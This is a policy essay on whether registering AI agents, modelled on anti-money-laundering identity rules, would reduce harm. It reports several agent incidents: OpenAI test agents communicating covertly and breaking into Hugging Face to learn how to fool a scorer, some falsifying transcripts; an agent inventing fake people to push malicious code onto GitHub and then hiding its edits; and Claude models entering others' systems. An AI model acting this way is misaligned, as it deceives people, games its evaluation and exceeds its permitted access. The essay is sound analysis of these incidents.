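Standards bodies have moved quickly since April, at least in producing drafts. According to the IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), the group responsible for OAuth received a new charter in June that covers agents acting for users, and several dozen drafts now address some part of the problem. By September another IETF group had adopted the proposal *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). Otsuka and colleagues had reviewed an earlier version,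 in which the security section was still a placeholder that read "TODO Security".

NIST is at an earlier stage. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists mostly of questions, including how to issue and revoke agents' keys. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session notice, reports over 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. The AI AGENT Act would give NIST 180 days, which might be enough for a single purchase, where NIST could point to existing work, but seems optimistic for chains of agents.

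### From a key to a defendant

A complete chain of signatures leads to whoever holds a key, but a court needs to know who is liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the legal attribution gap. Current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave it authority was entitled to do so. For example, an employee may hold a working key to the company's purchasing agent but have no right to commit the company to a five-year contract.

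This gap seems smaller when a company openly runs its own agent. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The passenger already knew whom to sue. Registration would help more when a victim has only a log entry, or when several companies' agents contributed to the loss.

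Registration would help only if the entry names a person or organisation behind the agent, which not every proposal requires. *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026) suggests a way for an agent with no human or organisation behind it to register itself in return for a payment. A law that merely required agents to be "registered" might accept such an entry, which would not help a victim find someone to sue.

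### What counts as one agent

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the counting problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant improve his home internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI visits because one of these systems used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the build number of the agent that approved the connection. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen, and it is unclear whether the other company's model was a separate actor or part of the same one.

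Whoever sets up a register of AI agents has to decide what each entry covers. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent (with its instructions and tools), the running process, and the authority somebody delegated to it. The same software would produce a different number of entries at each level, and the parts can change separately. Ramil and colleagues warn that someone could register an agent, build up a good reputation and then secretly swap in a malicious model. In a concept paper, NIST asks whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or depend on the task.

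A man could start a thousand copies of a shopping agent on rented servers. He could have each copy claim a $74 refund from a different shop for a parcel that did arrive, then delete them all four minutes later.

If the register lists programs, all thousand copies share one entry with the provider's honest customers, so a shop can't block it without turning those customers away. If it lists copies, there are a thousand entries, all out of date before the first complaint. One draft registry at the IETF would make identities scarce by requiring a separate physical security device for each one at its higher levels of assurance, but it also has a lower level that accepts software alone. If the register lists people, as Estonia's code does, all thousand copies can be traced to one man, and a complaint from the first shop could stop the rest.

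If registration is by person rather than by copy, one hijacked copy could get all of an honest operator's agents blocked. A sensible design would probably hold the person responsible but also give each copy its own number, so that the operator can find and stop the faulty one.

Running copies of an agent can also multiply its spending limit. Suppose the woman's provider runs ten copies to speed up the search, and each finds a suitable grinder. AP2 forbids an agent to present the same mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But this rule relies partly on the agents, which AP2 treats as untrusted, and the shops can't see one another's orders. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites an extension to AP2 that makes a mandate usable only once. The paper's own protocol sets the money aside against an overall limit before any copy can spend it, which would prevent the purchase of a second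 grinder.

### Three legal schemes and a thousand copies

Arbel and colleagues propose registering a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The owners would give a digital certificate to a managing AI, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. An act would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate. Copies of the AIs could be created or deleted without being registered, because the law would deal with the A-corp and its owners, who might be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

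Arbel and colleagues also intend the A-corp to provide "thick identity", a stable unit with coherent goals that the law can punish directly. They think this will be necessary because agents will increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and the A-corp would hold both, so the managing AI would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that shared control with the wrong AIs would lose their resources and disappear.

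The certificate works well for the thousand refund claims if the copies use it, because every claim then leads to the same A-corp, and the shops can sue both it and the man who owns it. The argument about incentives is weaker here, because an A-corp set up for four minutes of fraud has no future to protect, and its owner can withdraw its money before the shops notice. If the copies act without the certificate, the law can refuse to recognise their contracts, but that doesn't reduce the damage from a break-in. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, so they propose legal mandates that place duties on agents and on those who deal with them.

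In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) instead proposes attracting registrants with legal benefits. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration creates a recognised legal object and brings legal protections, including limited liability, though courts could set aside the limit on liability as they sometimes do for companies. Full registration also requires a surety bond (a guarantee that money will be available for claims) and a contract for resolving disputes. Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, which could allow the scheme to sustain itself without government mandates.

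A $100,000 bond would cover the $74,000 that the thousand shops lost, even if the copies were gone and nobody found the man. But he probably wouldn't post one. He could choose the basic tier or not register, and limited liability appeals to firms that expect to be around when someone sues. Limited liability may also make honest firms less careful, since a firm that can lose only a fixed amount has less reason to prevent damage beyond it. Werbach's scheme therefore seems better suited to compensating accident victims than to stopping fraud.

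Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which is meant to intervene earlier. It would register each AI system as a legal object and tie it to one or more identified legal persons. Each object would carry a "smart legal instrument", a set of terms that software can evaluate whenever the agent acts, taking account of the law in force at the time. The paper's definition of an agent includes copies that an agent makes of itself and groups of agents acting together, so these would also fall under the scheme.

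A clause limiting the whole group to five refund claims a day could stop the other 995 if every copy checked the same running total. It would work best for a retailer or bank whose own agents had gone wrong. The man with the thousand copies would leave the clause out unless the shops or the registry insisted on it. Software can also count refund claims more easily than it can tell whether a parcel arrived. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and they have not yet produced a formal threat model or tested the scheme empirically. Under AULA, as under the other two schemes, the man could also register his agents in a stolen name, or through a company whose listed owner doesn't know about them.

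## Which harms an identity rule can reach

The man with the thousand copies intends to steal and takes care to hide. Other owners of harmful agents have no such intent. Some are careless, like the woman whose agent gets stuck in a loop and orders the same grinder from two hundred shops. Others discover that their agent has done something they would never have allowed, such as breaking into another company's network to finish a task.

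An identifier will probably identify a careless owner, who has no reason to hide, but a criminal will use a false name if he can. When an agent acts against its operator's wishes, the operator may be properly registered and easy to reach, but the agent may not show the operator's credential while doing the damage.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that agents being tested had attacked outsiders. Their reports give dates, so we can see who knew whose agents they were, how long everyone else took to find out, and what a registered identity might have changed.

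### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, without the filters that normally block hacking. The agents had no direct internet access and no approved way to contact one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages anyway, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Nobody made any money, so a bank would have had nothing to report.

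METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company had records of more than 17,000 events and had told law enforcement, but it did not know which model the agents ran on. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains how the company learned that the agents were its own. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's systems. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI named itself publicly on 21 July.

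Connecting the agents with the company running them took nine days from the start of the attack and four from the disclosure. Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. A register that matched such names to an on-call contact might have let Hugging Face make the connection within hours.

By then most of the damage at Hugging Face was done. OpenAI's account of the intrusion ends on 13 July, and Hugging Face seems to have detected it around then. A quick answer might have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face. OpenAI was still running tests, and on 19 July agents took over more of its systems, partly with material that earlier agents had left behind. A call from Hugging Face on 16 July might have prevented that.

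Requiring a credential would not have kept these agents out, because they used login details that Hugging Face customers had exposed online. OpenAI (2026) reports that they also used other people's accounts on four more services, including one where they stored data. An investigator who looked up the owner of the storage account would have found an innocent customer. A private key that never leaves its owner's device is harder for someone else to obtain than a password, but it offers that protection with or without a register.

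OpenAI knew whose agents these were without a register, but during the weeks of warnings it did not decide to stop them. On 27 June an alert led staff to an earlier run of the same test, and the responders on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after agents had taken over an internal system, OpenAI took that system offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, then resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

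### What a lawsuit needs besides a name

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He already knew whom to sue because OpenAI had come forward four months earlier. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In its technical report, OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

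In effect, the two sides disagree about whether this was carelessness or agents acting against their operator's wishes. It may well have been both. The two are hard to separate whenever an operator could have supervised an agent better, and a registry entry can't show which one a case involved. To decide that, a court would need internal alerts, test logs and records of who decided what.

Those take much longer to get than a name. Forlini (2026) complained in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that, a week after OpenAI named itself, Hugging Face, the victim, had published 23 pages and OpenAI a short list. OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August. In its complaint, California says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California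 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Attorney General Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with material it had already published. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

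Whether such a suit deters anyone depends partly on how much it could cost the defendants. Bonta wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants together would owe up to $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants court orders making the company give up any profits from the practices and change how it tests, and these may matter more than the fines.

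### Fake people on GitHub

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that staff ran 122 times with seven models, after switching off the developers' filters and deliberately leaving internet access on. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces those 17 to nine of the model's 43 runs.

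In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

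AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and shut down every run within about an hour. It knew at once whose agents they were, while the maintainer knew only what the fake accounts showed. AISI published its report on 4 August, after working with GitHub to notify the users the model had contacted, so some of them may have waited a week or more to learn who was behind the messages.

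A rule that covered only agents would not have helped the maintainer, because the accounts posed as human. To keep the agent out, GitHub would have had to ask its human users for proof of identity too, at least before they could vouch for others' code. That is a far larger demand than registering agents. One agent also left public instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents followed them, so several agents might have used even a verified account.

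The prospect of being traced doesn't seem to restrain an agent of this kind either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often concluded on poor grounds that its targets were part of the test. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

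Traceability could still influence the people who run such tests, since they decide whether agents have internet access and whether anyone monitors them. AISI had not built monitoring for this exercise or told the agents to avoid deceiving people. It now requires a specific reason for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

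### Seven months without a name

The case for an identifier looks stronger in an incident from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models got into other people's systems without permission. Each time, the test's instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test and the connection was real, which is about as close to plain carelessness as the recorded cases come.

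Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, and described them on 30 July. It missed the January incident in that search and found it in August only because staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. It has notified everyone affected, but in the January case that took at least seven months.

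If each request had carried Anthropic's signature, the system's owner could have complained in January, provided they noticed the requests. An identifier might have shortened this incident more than any of the others. But the people who set up the test believed that nothing would reach the internet, so they had no reason to give the agent a credential to use there. A company could guard against this by signing everything that leaves its test systems, including those it believes are closed. That might have worked for a misconfigured connection, but it would have worked less well at OpenAI, where the agents sent much of their traffic through other people's services.

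Carelessness can also hurt only the operator. Suppose a man leaves an agent running over a weekend and it rents $6,000 worth of computing power. The cloud company bills his account, so it already knows whose agent it was. A spending cap would have limited his loss, while registration would only have recorded his name again.

### If the attacker had been a criminal

Until 20 July, Hugging Face had good reason to think its attacker was a criminal. It considered whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards on a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, or was using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

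When a criminal uses a hosted model, the provider has an account, a payment record and probably logs. It can close the account and pass the details to the police. An identity check at sign-up would make those details more useful, unless the criminal used a stolen or bought identity. With an open-weight model, there may be no provider with any information about the criminal, which leaves only the companies that rent them servers or give them accounts to identify or stop them.

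Hugging Face's response to the attack shows that running a model privately has become practical. Hosted models' safeguards blocked its requests to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A criminal with enough hardware could do the same. OpenAI's technical report treats deliberate attacks by groups of agents as a credible near-term threat.

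The one clear benefit of knowing who somebody was went to the victim, Hugging Face. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI afterwards admitted the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders its models without the restrictive filters. An identity check can let honest people do more, which gives them a reason to register besides avoiding punishment.

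A register would help most when a victim knows what an agent did but not who runs it. Suppose an agent offers code to an open-source project, a volunteer turns it down, and the agent publishes an article falsely accusing him of taking bribes. He may have a good legal claim, but he can't tell whom to bring it against. If the operator was careless, an identifier on the article could let the volunteer get it taken down the same day. But an operator who wanted to smear him would probably have chosen a website that asks for no credential.

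### What agents show about themselves today

In the OpenAI and AISI incidents, the agents used other people's identities or invented ones when dealing with outsiders. Identification was also weak inside OpenAI, where many research jobs shared a single credential for the internal software store. Agents at many other organisations share credentials too. In early July, OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new jobs. Separate credentials would presumably have made it easier to tell the agents apart and to cut off one without the others.

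The agents did name themselves so that other agents could identify them. METR describes one that called itself PHASEONE10841, apparently after its task, and a later agent that chose a similar name but made sure the two could be told apart. The later agent handed out hundreds of assignments, so the names worked well enough for organising work. But nobody had verified the names, and an outsider could not have traced one to a person or company.

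Even a good identifier needs a reliable record of what its holder did. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both may be true if the agents altered only some copies, but an investigator would want a record the agent can't write to.

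### The incidents nobody recorded

A supporter of registration could fairly object that these cases are a biased sample. The details of each are known because the operator kept logs, searched them and published the result. Identity looks unimportant when the responsible party has already admitted its role. If nobody discovers who ran an agent, there is no such report, so a list of well-documented incidents leaves out the harms that a register is meant to address.

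There is good evidence that many incidents go unreported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California requires the largest developers to report a critical safety incident to the state only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED points out that the others may have had failures they did not disclose.

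But much of this evidence supports a duty to report rather than a duty to register. OpenAI already knew about the incidents it had not made public, and a register of agents would not have revealed them to anyone else. Victims can also report an attack without knowing who did it, as Hugging Face did on 16 July. If unidentified agents were doing a great deal of serious damage, there should be more such disclosures, although some victims never notice an intrusion, mistake an agent for a person or prefer to keep quiet. The missing cases probably include many criminals who hide, many of whom would also have stayed off the register or given false information.

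The table below sets each kind of harm against the four routes from identity to less harm. It assumes that gatekeepers actually check credentials.

| Kind of harm | Refusing agents without a credential | Deterring the operator | Stopping the agent sooner | Finding a defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless operator harms himself, as with a runaway cloud bill | No effect | Little; he already pays | Little; a spending cap does more | Not needed |
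| Careless operator harms others, as with repeated orders or Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Little; the agent may have a valid credential | Some, if carelessness is costly | Strong, if the agent shows its identifier and the operator responds | Useful when the victim has only a log entry |
| Criminal using a hosted model | Some, until he borrows or buys an identity | Some, if he expects police to follow up | Good; the provider can close the account | Some, if the identity is real and he has money |
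| Criminal running an open-weight model | Some, if hosts and platforms all refuse him | Weak | Weak; no provider to call | Weak |
| Agent acts against its operator's wishes but shows its own credential | None; the credential is valid | Some; the operator may supervise better | Strong | Good, though fault remains open |
| Agent acts against its operator's wishes under a borrowed or invented identity, as at Hugging Face and on GitHub | Weak, unless people must prove who they are too | Some, if the operator expects to be found out | Weak at first; the trail may lead to an innocent person | Depends on logs and on the operator coming forward |

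## How much money laundering the bank rules stop

Nobody has run a register of AI agents for long enough to see whether it reduces harm. Banks have identified customers and reported suspicions under a common international standard since the 1990s, so their record is the best available evidence on what such a system achieves. Critics usually reduce that record to the interdiction rate, the share of criminal money that authorities freeze or confiscate. Most estimates put it at around 1% or lower.

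Judged by that number alone, the case for copying the rules is very weak. The number leaves out a good deal of what they do, but the evidence on those other effects isn't very encouraging either.

### Where the low percentages come from

The rate is the money that authorities take from criminals divided by the money that criminals make. Police and courts can in principle count what they take, but what criminals make is always an estimate because criminals don't file accounts.

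The best-known global figure comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Its *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) pooled earlier studies and concluded that crime earned about $2.1 trillion in 2009, or 3.6% of world GDP. About $1.6 trillion of that was available to launder through the financial system. Authorities seized or froze much less than 1% of the laundered money, "probably around 0.2%", which implies about $3.2 billion. UNODC estimated that between 2.1% and 4% of world GDP was laundered, so $3.2 billion would be between 0.14% and 0.26% of the laundered money.

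Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated an even lower rate, less than 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the calculation, in which authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while firms spend a hundred times as much on compliance. Pol's rate is half of UNODC's mainly because Pol divided the money intercepted by everything criminals earn, while UNODC divided it only by what they launder. Their figures for the money intercepted differ very little. Pol also concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings cannot be definitive, which people often omit when they quote the 0.1%.

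### One estimate, halved and doubled

The European figure is the easiest to examine because Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) explains how it was calculated. Europol, the EU's police agency, asked the national offices that trace criminal assets what they had frozen and confiscated between 2010 and 2014. Fifteen offices supplied figures for confiscation. Europol averaged each office's figures over the years, left out the highest and the lowest, and got €38.8 million per country per year. Confiscations equalled about 0.009% of GDP in the countries that answered, and Europol assumed the same percentage for the whole EU to get €1.2 billion a year.

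The estimate of criminal earnings came from Transcrime, an Italian research centre, which had put the revenue of illicit markets in the EU at about €110 billion a year. Dividing €1.2 billion by €110 billion gives 1.1%, and Europol reported that criminals keep the other 98.9%. The same calculation for the €2.4 billion in frozen assets gives 2.2%.

Now suppose that Transcrime's estimate was twice too high or twice too low.

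| Money taken per year | If criminals earn €55 billion | If they earn €110 billion | If they earn €220 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confiscated, Europol's estimate: €1.2 billion | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Frozen, Europol's estimate: €2.4 billion | 4.4% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Confiscated, with the largest reporter put back: €2.6 billion | 4.7% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

The count of confiscated money may be as unreliable as the estimate of criminal earnings, which is why the table includes the bottom row. To keep its average conservative, Europol left out the office that reported the most each year. In 2013, that office alone reported confiscating almost €4 billion, more than three times Europol's estimate for the entire EU. Putting the largest office back each year gives about €2.6 billion a year from at most fourteen offices. That figure may be too high because some offices reported everything they were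 holding instead of what they had taken that year, so the same property could be counted several times.

Europol's and UNODC's figures also differ mostly because they use different estimates of criminal earnings. Europol used Transcrime's estimate of €110 billion, about 0.9% of the EU's GDP. If European criminals earned 3.6% of GDP, as UNODC estimated for the world, Europol's confiscation rate would fall from 1.1% to about 0.25%.

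So the rate could easily be wrong by a factor of four, but it would still be low. For €1.2 billion to be 10% of criminal earnings, Europe's criminals would have to make only €12 billion a year, about a ninth of Transcrime's estimate. The data are too weak to justify the decimal point in 98.9%, but the system probably doesn't take most of the money.

### The 2 percent attributed to Interpol

McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* cites Interpol, the international police organisation, for the claim that the financial industry detects only about 2% of global financial crime flows. People often cite this figure in support of new technology.

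The closest match is a remark to reporters by Jürgen Stock, then Interpol's secretary general. According to Free Press Journal, he said that only 2–3% of an estimated $2–3 trillion in illegal trade "is currently tracked and returned to the victims", and that over 96% goes undetected. The newspaper mentions no study behind these numbers. Detecting money is also different from returning it to victims, because a bank may report a suspicious transfer and the money may still be gone by the time anyone acts.

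Interpol has also given a lower figure. INTERPOL (2022) estimated in March that law enforcement intercepts less than 1% of the criminal funds in the international financial system, and Stock gave the same figure in October, according to Business Standard. Victims can't recover money that nobody intercepted, so the 2% and the less than 1% are hard to reconcile if they describe the same pool of money. The 2% seems to be a rough impression from someone well placed to form one.

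Official bodies have published newer figures since 2024, but these mostly count cases and recoveries. INTERPOL said in a 2026 assessment that it had supported more than 1,500 transnational fraud cases since 2024, involving $1.1 billion in lost, not recovered, assets. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) still gives a range of 0.1% to 1.1% for the rate itself, relying partly on the UNODC and Europol reports. *Commission Assesses EU’s Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime* (Wahl, 2020) reports that the European Commission was also still using Europol's percentages in 2020.

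One recent programme has a far higher rate. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US financial intelligence unit, works with police and its foreign counterparts to stop stolen money while it is still moving. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) says that the programme received reports of $362.6 million in stolen funds that year. Its partners froze $182.2 million of this, about half, and victims got $95.5 million back. Somebody had noticed and reported these thefts, so the 50% rate does not cover money that nobody was looking for. It does suggest that tracing works much better when a victim complains quickly and somebody at the other end can freeze the account.

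### What a seizure rate leaves out

Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, doubt that anyone can judge the rules by estimates like these. They find no credible estimate of the total amount laundered, globally or nationally, or of most of the serious harms that the rules are meant to prevent. They add that governments have done very little to evaluate whether any particular measure works. So after more than thirty years, neither critics nor supporters can show whether the system works.

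Large estimates of laundering may also overstate what anybody could seize. Many criminals "offend to spend", according to a paper from TNI, a research institute in Amsterdam. If a drug dealer spends the week's takings on rent and restaurants, no bank account will hold the money, however good the bank's checks are.

More fundamentally, the interdiction rate doesn't measure deterrence. Suppose strict rules persuaded half of Europe's criminals to give up, so that their earnings fell from €110 billion to €55 billion and confiscations fell from €1.2 billion to €0.6 billion. Crime would have halved, but the interdiction rate would still be 1.1%.

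The rules may also raise costs for criminals who keep offending, an effect the blog Moneyness (2023) calls the "AML tax". Traffickers who can't deposit cash in a bank have to smuggle banknotes or pay someone else to disguise them, and the blog cites research on the cost of smuggling currency in the drug trade. These extra costs don't appear in figures for seized money. They should make crime less profitable, but showing by how much, and whether traffickers commit less crime as a result, requires different evidence.

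Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, assessed the American system in several ways and judged that it "seems far from effective", though they acknowledged that its efficacy is hard to measure.

### What happened when countries tightened the rules

Rich countries tend to have both strict banking rules and less crime, so comparing countries won't show whether the rules caused the lower crime. Fracassi and colleagues addressed this problem by using the evaluation timetable of FATF, the body that sets the international standard. FATF evaluates each country about once a decade, in an order it decides at the start of each round. Countries that do badly can end up on a public list that deters foreign banks and investors, so countries prepare for their evaluations. More than 85% of the improvement in their compliance comes in the three years after an evaluation begins.

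The timing therefore works a little like an experiment. If one country was evaluated in 2015 and a similar country wasn't due until 2022, a difference that opened up between them after 2015 is probably due to the tighter rules. Fracassi and colleagues matched each evaluated country with five others that had similar compliance, income and population, and compared them over the next four years.

Detected money laundering cases rose by 31% in the evaluated countries, or by 37% according to a later version of the paper. Fracassi and colleagues found no measurable change in fraud, corruption, bribery, the retail price of drugs, overdoses, drug treatment or several measures of human trafficking. The result for drug prices particularly counts against the idea of an AML tax, since a large increase in traffickers' costs should have raised those prices.

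Fracassi and colleagues warn against concluding that the rules have no effect on crime. Crime statistics are noisy, four years may be too short to show an effect, and better detection can raise recorded crime even as deterrence reduces actual crime. That last problem applies less to overdoses, because counting them doesn't depend on police catching anyone. The 31% may mean that banks got better at spotting launderers, or that prosecutors brought more cases under existing laws because the evaluators were coming.

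*Drug Money and Bank Lending*, by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, studies a 2008 order that required Colombian banks to set up systems to prevent money laundering. It compares towns where police had previously confiscated a lot of cocaine with towns where they had confiscated little. After the order, a town with one standard deviation more exposure to the drug trade had 1.2% lower deposit growth, a drop of 12.4% from the average before the order. This is good evidence that such rules can keep dirty money out of banks.

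The drop became noticeable only about 18 months after the rule took effect, when prosecutors started receiving far more money laundering cases. Colombia's bank regulator had already asked for KYC procedures in 1996, and the country had created a financial intelligence unit in 1999, yet in 2005 that unit received only 36 reports it could use to start an investigation. The banks seem to have lost the traffickers' deposits once there was a real prospect that somebody would follow up.

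Keeping drug money out of banks didn't end the cocaine trade, though. Slutzky and colleagues cite a UN estimate that Colombia's capacity to produce cocaine rose by 31% between 2016 and 2017. Production depends on many things besides banking, and might have been even higher without the rule. The lost deposits also hurt honest people, because the affected banks lent less in towns with little drug trafficking, and small firms there shrank.

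Bank rules probably push some money laundering elsewhere instead of stopping it. Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024), in *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations*, studied what happened in the United States after Caribbean financial havens tightened their rules. Business activity increased in American counties with offshore financial links to those havens, especially among small firms, in industries at high risk of laundering and in areas with a lot of drug trafficking. The researchers conclude that criminals had set up front companies at home to replace the accounts they could no longer use abroad. They inferred this from the pattern and did not directly identify any front companies, but it is hard to explain otherwise why Caribbean banking rules would increase small-business activity in American drug-trafficking areas.

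These studies test whole packages of rules. A FATF evaluation may lead a country to improve its identity checks, reporting, prosecutions or all three, so we can't tell from the results how much the identity checks contributed. Researchers have tested identity checks separately by trying to get past them.

### Who reads the reports

Supporters argue that the rules' main product is information. In the United States, banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which the law requires whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing looks suspicious.

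How much of this the authorities use depends on how "use" is defined. The figures below measure different things, and people on both sides of the argument tend to quote the one that supports their position.

| What "used" could mean | Figure |
|---|---|
| Someone opened the report | About 5.4% of currency transaction reports, 2014–2023 |
| Investigators searched the database during a case | 94% of tax agency criminal cases, 2025 |
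| The database held a report on the main suspect | 88.6% of tax agency criminal cases opened in 2025 |
| A report started the case | 11.7% of tax agency criminal cases opened in 2025 |

The 5.4% comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counted roughly 167 million of these reports over ten years, so police and other agencies opened about nine million. Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) adds that the percentage covers reports opened through FinCEN's portal, and that some agencies also have copies on internal systems. The percentage doesn't cover suspicious activity reports, which are fewer and should be more useful, since a bank files one only when something seems wrong.

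The figures for criminal cases come from *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), published by the IRS, the American tax agency. The Bank Secrecy Act is the main American law on these reports. There was a report on the main suspect in 88.6% of cases, but two-thirds of the suspects had a currency transaction report, which anyone who runs a busy restaurant might have. Interpreting the 88.6% requires knowing how many similar people who were never suspects also have reports. The IRS also gives a 98% conviction rate for the cases with reports that it recommended for prosecution, but no rate for cases without reports.

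Anthony (2026) focuses on the 11.7% in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He estimates that the IRS opened 2,631 investigations that year and that only about 275 of them began with a report. His count seems to leave out cases that began with a cash report, which would bring it to about 308. He argues that the reports mostly help after investigators have already noticed a crime, when they could get a warrant for the bank's records.

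Comparing all 28.7 million reports with one agency's cases is unfair, because FinCEN says that 464 agencies can search the database. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports in the same year. But FinCEN doesn't say how many of those cases began with a report, so nobody can tell whether the FBI would have made the arrests anyway. FinCEN can't easily find out, either. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022), GAO found that FinCEN receives only limited data from law enforcement on how agencies use the reports.

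FinCEN's other evidence is a survey in which 86% of about 1,400 users said they had used data they found to open a new investigation or examination. This result and the 11.7% figure can both be true, although Anthony thinks they conflict. An investigator who once opened a case from a report would presumably say yes even if most of his cases began another way. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

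Anthony also repeats a story from William Fox, a former director of FinCEN. Fox was delighted to learn that the FBI used FinCEN's data, and when he asked what for, he was told it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address. Anthony tells this as a joke at FinCEN's expense, but most proposals for registering agents are meant to make it possible to find a name and address.

American police already have a more direct way to find a suspect's accounts. When they have credible evidence against somebody, they can ask FinCEN to send the name to thousands of financial institutions, which check whether they hold an account for that person. In fiscal year 2025, agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and companies and got 64,259 matches, an average of about nine for each person or company. This requires banks to know who their customers are, but not to have reported any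 of them beforehand.

### Why bigger fines can produce worse reports

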